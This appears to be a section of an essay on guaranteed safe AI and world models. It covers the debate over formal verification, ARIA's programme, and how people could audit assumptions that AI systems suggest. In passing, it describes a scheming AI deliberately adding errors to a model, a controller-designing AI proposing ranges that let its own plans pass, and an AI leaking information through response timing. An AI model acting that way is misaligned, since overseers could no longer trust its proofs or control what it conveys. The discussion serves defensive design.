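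Suppose demand really exceeds 13.5 MW on 1 evening in 10,000, but the owner wants to hold back only 6 MWh, which requires a limit of 13 MW or less. Analysts have to choose which years to include, how to treat holidays and which curve to fit. Reasonable choices give estimates that scatter around 13.5 MW with a standard deviation of 0.3 MW, so a single analysis has about a 5% chance of giving 13 MW or less. If the owner commissions up to ten independent analyses and stops at the first that is low enough, the chance of getting one rises to 39%. This can happen without anyone falsifying anything, and the final report would look fine on its own.

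People can skew forecasts in the same way, but skewing a bound is easier because everyone knows exactly which number would make the proof succeed. It is also easier to spot, because lowering a limit from 13.5 to 13 MW is one visible change, while a forecaster can get the same effect through several small adjustments.

The town could reduce this pressure by having people with no share in the trading income set the range before anybody designs the controller. It could also require a record of every range the engineers tried. ARIA plans a store for models and proofs that keeps failed attempts as well as successful ones. The store is meant to let many AI agents work on the same proof, but a regulator could use its history to count how many ranges failed before one passed.

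### The dispute over world models

Supporters and critics of guaranteed safe AI have argued since 2024 about whether anyone can write good enough world models. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. In the near term, he expects guarantees to cover only rough approximations of what AI systems do over short periods. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

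Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it won't produce anything dangerous. He argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus affects people is to simulate the virus and a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data on its starting state. Google scientists' map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

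Ammann replies that this shows only that exact prediction is infeasible. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she says, it is enough to check whether any pair of one protein that the virus codes for and one protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus into a cell. Each check involves a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. She accepts that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

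Testing whether a virus can enter human cells is the best example in the dispute of a bound that needs less science than a prediction. With 30 viral proteins and 5,000 human ones (round figures for illustration), there would be 150,000 pairs to check, which is a lot of work but far less than simulating a body. However, the engineers still have to decide what to include. Dickson mentions that someone could do harm by using gene-editing tools to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA, and the test doesn't cover that.

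In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He pointed out that about 40% of human RNA is unknown and that the calculations would involve quantum chemistry. Ammann's test doesn't depend on knowing what all the RNA does, but it may still involve quantum chemistry, since someone has to calculate whether each pair of proteins interacts.

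Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, defended a different proposal in the discussion of Ammann's post. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This proof would be much easier to trust because it contains no biology, but the board would have to make all the biological judgments when it wrote the list.

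In the same discussion, a critic who had attended the workshop for the 2024 paper said it was "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can avoid being vacuous. The critic also argued that anyone who believed in the guarantee would have no use for monitoring. That objection is weak, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor checks some of them. The first objection is harder to answer without an example. One defender replied that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA and others were funding projects that would test it.

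The critic also complained that supporters talk about well-understood, closed domains when they defend the method's feasibility, and about powerful AI in general when they explain why it matters. This seems the stronger criticism. Ammann says the method suits domains with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She hopes many narrow applications would add up to wide coverage and protect infrastructure against attacks by more general systems.

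Ammann's example of a simple model that works is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulator. The hardest part to simulate was the soft rubber of the bat, and three extra springs in the simulator were a good enough substitute for the robot to beat most people. This is evidence that a crude model can be useful, but not that engineers can bound its error. Ammann notes that the springs have no certified error bound.

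Another reader asked how anyone could write a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Someone suggested assuming that no message shorter than $N$ bits can manipulate a person, and limiting the AI's communication accordingly. Ammann had described a way to enforce such a limit. If a solution is proven to be correct and unique, the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But the person who suggested the limit said that nobody knows a good value for $N$. The value would also depend on the time period, since 1,000 bits in a minute may be more dangerous than 1,000 bits in a year. The AI could also pass on extra information through how long it takes to answer. So although the bound is easy to write down, choosing $N$ would take scientific knowledge that nobody has.

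Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to the general objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to prefer written assumptions to hidden ones, but it doesn't show that a world model needs fewer of them. Counting 82 years of evenings without a blackout, for example, requires no model of demand, only the assumption that the evenings are independent and alike. The advantage of a world model is that nobody has to wait 82 years. Ammann claims only that it isn't clear that guaranteed safe AI needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches.

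By May 2026, ARIA's programme thesis described the same weak point as the critics. As AI systems produce more proofs, ARIA writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people need to audit these carefully. People don't have to take more on trust than before, since a theorem prover rejects wrong proofs whoever wrote them. They still have to judge, mostly, how the world behaves and what counts as safe. For models in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, ARIA suggests verifiers may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, which is a much weaker result than a bound that contains the truth.

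### Which judgments an AI system could make

Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model, propose edits and produce surprising examples that reveal gaps. She doesn't want them to automate the modelling completely, because the result could then contain their mistakes, or errors that a scheming system had added deliberately. People could check an AI system's suggestions more thoroughly for some decisions than for others.

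| Judgment | What an AI system could do | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Search research and accident reports for missing ones | Experts can check each suggestion, but not that the list is complete |
| Interactions | Propose how one quantity affects another | Engineers, by experiment |
| Ranges | Estimate them from records | Analysts, by measuring coverage on new evenings |
| Extremes | Look for physical limits and for cases in other towns | Engineers can inspect a circuit breaker, but nobody can soon test a figure of 1 in 20,000 |
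| Dependence | Look for events that strain several parts at once | Anyone who can follow one scenario |
| Acceptable risk | Explain what each ceiling would mean in practice | The town decides |
| Width | Calculate the income lost for each range | The owner, from past prices |

Letting an AI system widen a range is much safer than letting it narrow one. The wider range contains the original, so a proof that succeeds in the wider model also holds in the original. The worst an AI system can do by widening a range is make the bound useless, which people would notice straight away. If it narrows a range wrongly, the proof can become unsound without anyone noticing. The town could therefore automatically accept every suggestion to widen a range and require a person to approve every suggestion to narrow one.

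This matters most if the same AI system both designs the controller and suggests the ranges, because it could learn to propose ranges that let its own plans pass, even if nobody intended that. The town could use a different AI model for each job. ARIA says it is an open question how far its tools can rely on AI agents, because the answer depends on how reliable and well aligned those agents are.

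Auditing would also take a lot of time. ARIA wants a small human team to be able to steer and check the work of a much larger group of AI agents. Suppose the agents write a model of a regional grid with 2,000 assumptions, and an expert spends 20 minutes on each. That is 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work. If 20 of the assumptions are wrong and the expert has a 5% chance of missing each one, the chance of catching them all is 36%.

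The margins for each assumption could help the expert decide where to spend time. If the verifier shows that 1,900 of the assumptions could be badly wrong without breaking the ceiling, the expert can spend nearly seven hours on each of the other 100. The verifier would also have to test combinations of errors. On a hot evening, demand may be a little higher than the model allows and the line may carry a little less, and the battery could run out even though it would have lasted through either problem alone.
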